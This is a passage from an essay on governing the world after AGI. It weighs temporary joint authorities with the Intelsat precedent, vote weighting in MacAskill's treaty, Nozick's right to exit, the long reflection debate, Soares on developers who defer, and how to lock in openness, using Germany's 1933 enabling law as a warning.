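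### Authority with an end date

An authority is easier to undo if its powers expire. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* recommends that any joint AGI project begin under explicitly temporary rules, because designing a good world government is very hard and people would do it better with more thought and AGI's help. The precedent is Intelsat, the satellite organisation on which MacAskill modelled his international project.

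According to Forethought's history of Intelsat, the United States was far ahead in satellite technology in 1964 and wanted a quick agreement. Intelsat's interim terms gave it 60.1% of the votes and ensured that its share could never fall below 50.5%. Important decisions also needed support from other members holding 12.5% of the votes, so the United States couldn't make them alone. In return for these terms, it promised to negotiate permanent ones later, which it expected to be less favourable. It then tried to prolong the interim terms as long as possible.

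Talks on the permanent terms ran from 1969 to 1971. The terms, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40%, moved management from an American company to Intelsat itself over several years, and set out a procedure for members who wanted separate satellite systems. The United States, which had been dominant, gave up much of its control roughly as it had promised.

But the conditions were unusually favourable. Everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so the other members knew their bargaining position would improve. The first country to build AGI might expect its lead to grow, and Forethought accepts that such a country would then be less willing to trade later influence for early control. Intelsat also had no power to disarm its members.

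MacAskill's draft treaty for an AGI project calls for permanent arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. It doesn't specify what happens if the deadline passes without agreement. If the interim rules continued, whoever benefited from them would have no reason to compromise. If the authority's powers lapsed instead, every member would have a reason to negotiate, but the dangers the authority had contained might return.

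If each of ten actors has a 0.5% chance per century of destroying the world, as in the earlier figures, a one-year gap in protection adds a risk of about 0.05%. Letting the powers lapse would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of a permanent tyranny by more than that. But if new weapons raised the danger to 5% a year, even a short gap could be reckless.

A temporary authority could also use its term to make itself permanent. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note that an institution needn't be very stable at first, because it could reach lock-in escape velocity later. They add that this gradual stabilisation could be part of a careful deliberation by all of humanity, but that a small group could follow the same steps.

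An end date therefore depends on other people's ability to enforce it when it arrives. Members would have to keep something that the authority couldn't take from them, such as chip factories, armies or parts of the key to its AI. Under MacAskill's plan, two-thirds of the founding members would have to agree before the model weights could be decrypted. If the founders had to renew their consent every year, the project would stop unless they did so. This safeguard would fail if one country secretly copied the weights while they were decrypted, and the United States would pose the greatest risk because it would host half of the data centres.

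### Dividing the votes

While a joint authority lasts, its members need a way to make decisions. One vote per person becomes risky once a country can create digital citizens. Suppose one country has 300 million people and another has 100 million. If the smaller country creates a billion digital citizens, it holds 79% of the votes. One vote per country would overrepresent small countries. Forethought calculates that around a hundred of them would have at least a hundred times as much voting power per person as the United States.

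Forethought therefore prefers to give larger countries more votes and to fix each country's share, so that no country can gain votes by increasing its population. But fixed shares can become very unfair as populations change, which is another reason to give them an end date. Countries with small shares may also reject the system. According to *lit review of some international organisations*, developing countries began campaigning against weighted voting in the 1960s and 1970s.

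MacAskill would give the United States 52% of the shares and the eight other founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries that kept the rules, and investors could buy the remaining 23%. Ordinary matters would need a simple majority, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as which values to give the AI and when to release it, would need two-thirds of the votes. The United States and all eight other founders would together have 67%, just enough to pass them.

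However, companies and private investors could buy shares but not vote. If they bought the whole 23%, and the rules counted only voting shares, the United States would hold 67.5% of the votes (52 ÷ 77) and could pass major decisions alone. In MacAskill's summary of the plan, major decisions also need the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, which would prevent this, but the draft treaty omits that requirement. The United States could also block any amendment to the treaty, because everyone else together would have at most 48%.

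Even well-designed voting rules are easier to drop than competition between separate projects. The members of a single project could suspend its audits and voting thresholds at one emergency meeting, and no outsider would have comparable AI to resist with. Five independent companies remain rivals unless they all agree to merge or a government forces them to, which it could do with a single law. Kill switches in several countries fall in between, since a vote alone doesn't remove them, but somebody who seized the data centres might.

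Voting rules also do nothing about a flaw in the AI that all the members use. A joint project could do better on the second test if it let outside developers stay only slightly behind, so that some of them had working alternatives. But that would weaken its monopoly, which is the main reason for having a single project.

### Freedom to leave

A right to leave protects people without requiring them to win a vote. Somin argues that people choose more carefully when they "vote with their feet". One ballot rarely changes an election, so voters have little reason to study the issues, but someone who moves to another country gets the government she chose. Nobody could leave a world government. It might ease movement between its regions by abolishing border controls, but Somin warns that it might not, since many national governments restrict movement within their own territory.

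Nozick built a political ideal on this freedom in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He argued that people differ too much for any one society to be best for all of them, and that nobody understands human life well enough to design a perfect society in advance. His alternative was a *framework for utopia*, in which people form many communities, recruit members and leave those they dislike. Communities disappear if nobody wants to live in them, and others copy the successful ones. A minimal state enforces the framework by preventing violence and keeping its promises to protect people's rights.

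The communities needn't be libertarian. One could abolish private property or require daily prayer, as long as its members had joined voluntarily. No community could force its way of life on another. The framework resembles MacAskill's exploratory world, but puts more weight on individual consent than on discovering the right values.

It does well on the second test, because a mistake in one community doesn't have to spread. It also lets people undo their own choices, if they can afford to move and another community will admit them. Nozick recognised that children are a difficulty, since they haven't chosen their community and may never hear about the others. AI could make this much worse, because a community could use it to design its children's preferences so that they never wanted to leave, even though they were free to.

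Freedom of movement doesn't help with the first test. If weapons rules differed between communities, people who wanted to engineer a plague would move to the most permissive one. A commenter on Neyman's proposal suggests several night watchmen with separate jurisdictions, with people free to choose between them. That would protect people against a tyrannical watchman but not against a virus from the laxest jurisdiction, so the few rules against worldwide dangers would still have to apply everywhere.

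### The long reflection

Some philosophers want civilisation to postpone its most important choices for much longer than a treaty's interim term. MacAskill's *long reflection* is a stable period in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and people can debate what a flourishing society would be. In Ord's version, humanity would first reduce existential risk and keep it low, then reflect, and only afterwards take irreversible steps to fulfil its potential. Proposed lengths for the reflection range from a few centuries to a million years.

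Hanson thinks its supporters underestimate the power they would need. To prevent a nuclear war, an authority has to stop a few exceptional acts, but many irreversible changes accumulate from millions of small choices. Cities came to be built around cars without any single decision, for example, and rebuilding them all would now be enormously expensive. Preventing such changes for centuries would require a world government that interfered in ordinary life. Hanson adds that people might grow to like their static world, and that it might never end if a small group could veto ending it.

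*MacAskill on Value Lock-In* also argues that any central power able to promote reflection and limit competition could itself make one set of values permanent. It argues that this reflection would probably achieve less than MacAskill expects, because expert debate has probably not done much to change values in the past.

Some defenders reply that the long reflection could allow almost any change that people might later reverse. Hanson answers that reversibility is always a question of difficulty, and that it isn't clear that anything except extinction is strictly irreversible. He is right, but some changes are far harder to reverse than others. People can rebuild a city, but they can't call back a spacecraft that left for another galaxy at almost the speed of light. An authority that delayed only such launches would have to monitor rockets but wouldn't have to monitor everyone's daily life.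 Values would still drift in the meantime, so this narrower version would keep the stars available without ensuring that later generations used them well.

Reaching the long reflection might also involve irreversible choices. Stocker's *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* gives the examples of certain political reforms and the technological alteration of human beings. *Long reflection*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that measures to reduce existential risk often close off moral options, so it is misleading to treat safety and reflection as separate stages. A world government created to make humanity safe could be one such measure.

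More time may not be enough, either. In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Dai (2026) argues that people are bad at philosophy, don't realise how bad they are, care too much about status and are easy to manipulate. They could reflect for centuries and still reach a terrible conclusion, or stop too early out of overconfidence. Dai therefore expects humanity to become secure only after largely correcting these flaws, while Ord's plan puts security first.

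In reply, Ord agreed with much of this. He sees the long reflection as a continuation of the messy process through which philosophy, politics and religion have improved morality over thousands of years. He would be cautious about formalising it, because a formal procedure might get stuck. A commenter adds that people mostly correct one another, since they have different blind spots, and that a few AI systems doing much of society's thinking could undermine this. If everyone consulted the same AI, a long reflection could fail the second test even without censorship.

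### Developers who decline to choose

A small group might have to act before any worldwide deliberation begins. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, argues that if governments fail to manage the arrival of AGI, whoever first learns to build it safely must prevent others from destroying the world with it. But he thinks they should avoid deciding what the future contains. He compares making today's values permanent to an ancient civilisation such as Rome doing so two thousand years ago.

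Soares therefore argues that the developers should first end the immediate danger and then hand the larger questions to some process that allows moral growth. Once the danger had passed, nobody would need to settle those questions quickly. Even a worldwide vote would be a mistake if it settled everything at once, because it would make the present generation's errors permanent.

Soares is fairly optimistic that developers would do this, partly because the serious alignment researchers he knows of want to. But a chief executive, general or president might control the AI instead of the researchers, and even a sincere group could change its mind after discovering how much power it had. The developers would in effect be a temporary authority with no end date and nobody able to enforce one. They would also have to choose the process that replaced them, including who could take part, so they couldn't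 avoid influencing the result.

### Making openness permanent

An open future might still include torture or conquest, and anyone who wants to rule these out for ever has to lock something in. MacAskill calls this the *lock-in paradox*. He suggests, for example, that international rules might stop any country from becoming too populous, much as competition law stops one company from dominating a market. This would protect small cultures but permanently restrict those that value large families. Hanson suspects that many people favour such limits because they think they already know the best values and fear that those values would lose.

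Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe an alternative, an institution that only a few endorsed sources of change can alter. If voting were one of them, the institution's AI guards would resist a coup but obey a properly conducted vote. This would still lock in the voting procedure, but it would leave open what people vote for. Finnveden et al. acknowledge that building such an institution might require some of the same methods as locking in a particular creed, so people would have to check very carefully which of the two they were building.

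Germany's history shows why it matters which sources of change the founders endorse. In March 1933 the German parliament used the constitution's amendment procedure to let Hitler's government make laws without it. The Nazis had already arrested many opposition members or driven them into hiding, and armed men surrounded the building during the vote. Guards of the constitution who checked only for a two-thirds majority would have enforced the result. The drafters of West Germany's 1949 constitution barred amendments to its principles of human dignity and federalism, but they also provided that the whole document would lapse if the German people freely adopted another.

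AI guards with similar instructions would have to decide what "freely" means and who "the people" are. Digital minds might claim a vote, and a ruler might have designed half the electorate. The founders could settle these questions in advance, but then their judgement would be permanent. If they let later voters change the list of endorsed sources, a majority could replace elections with a leader's orders.

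A partial remedy is to make the list much slower to change than ordinary law. For example, a change might need approval in two votes held thirty years apart, with several independently governed societies checking that each vote was free. Guards who enforced this rule would have blocked the German law of 1933. But if the founders had left some people off the list of voters, the same rule would make those people wait at least thirty years to be added.
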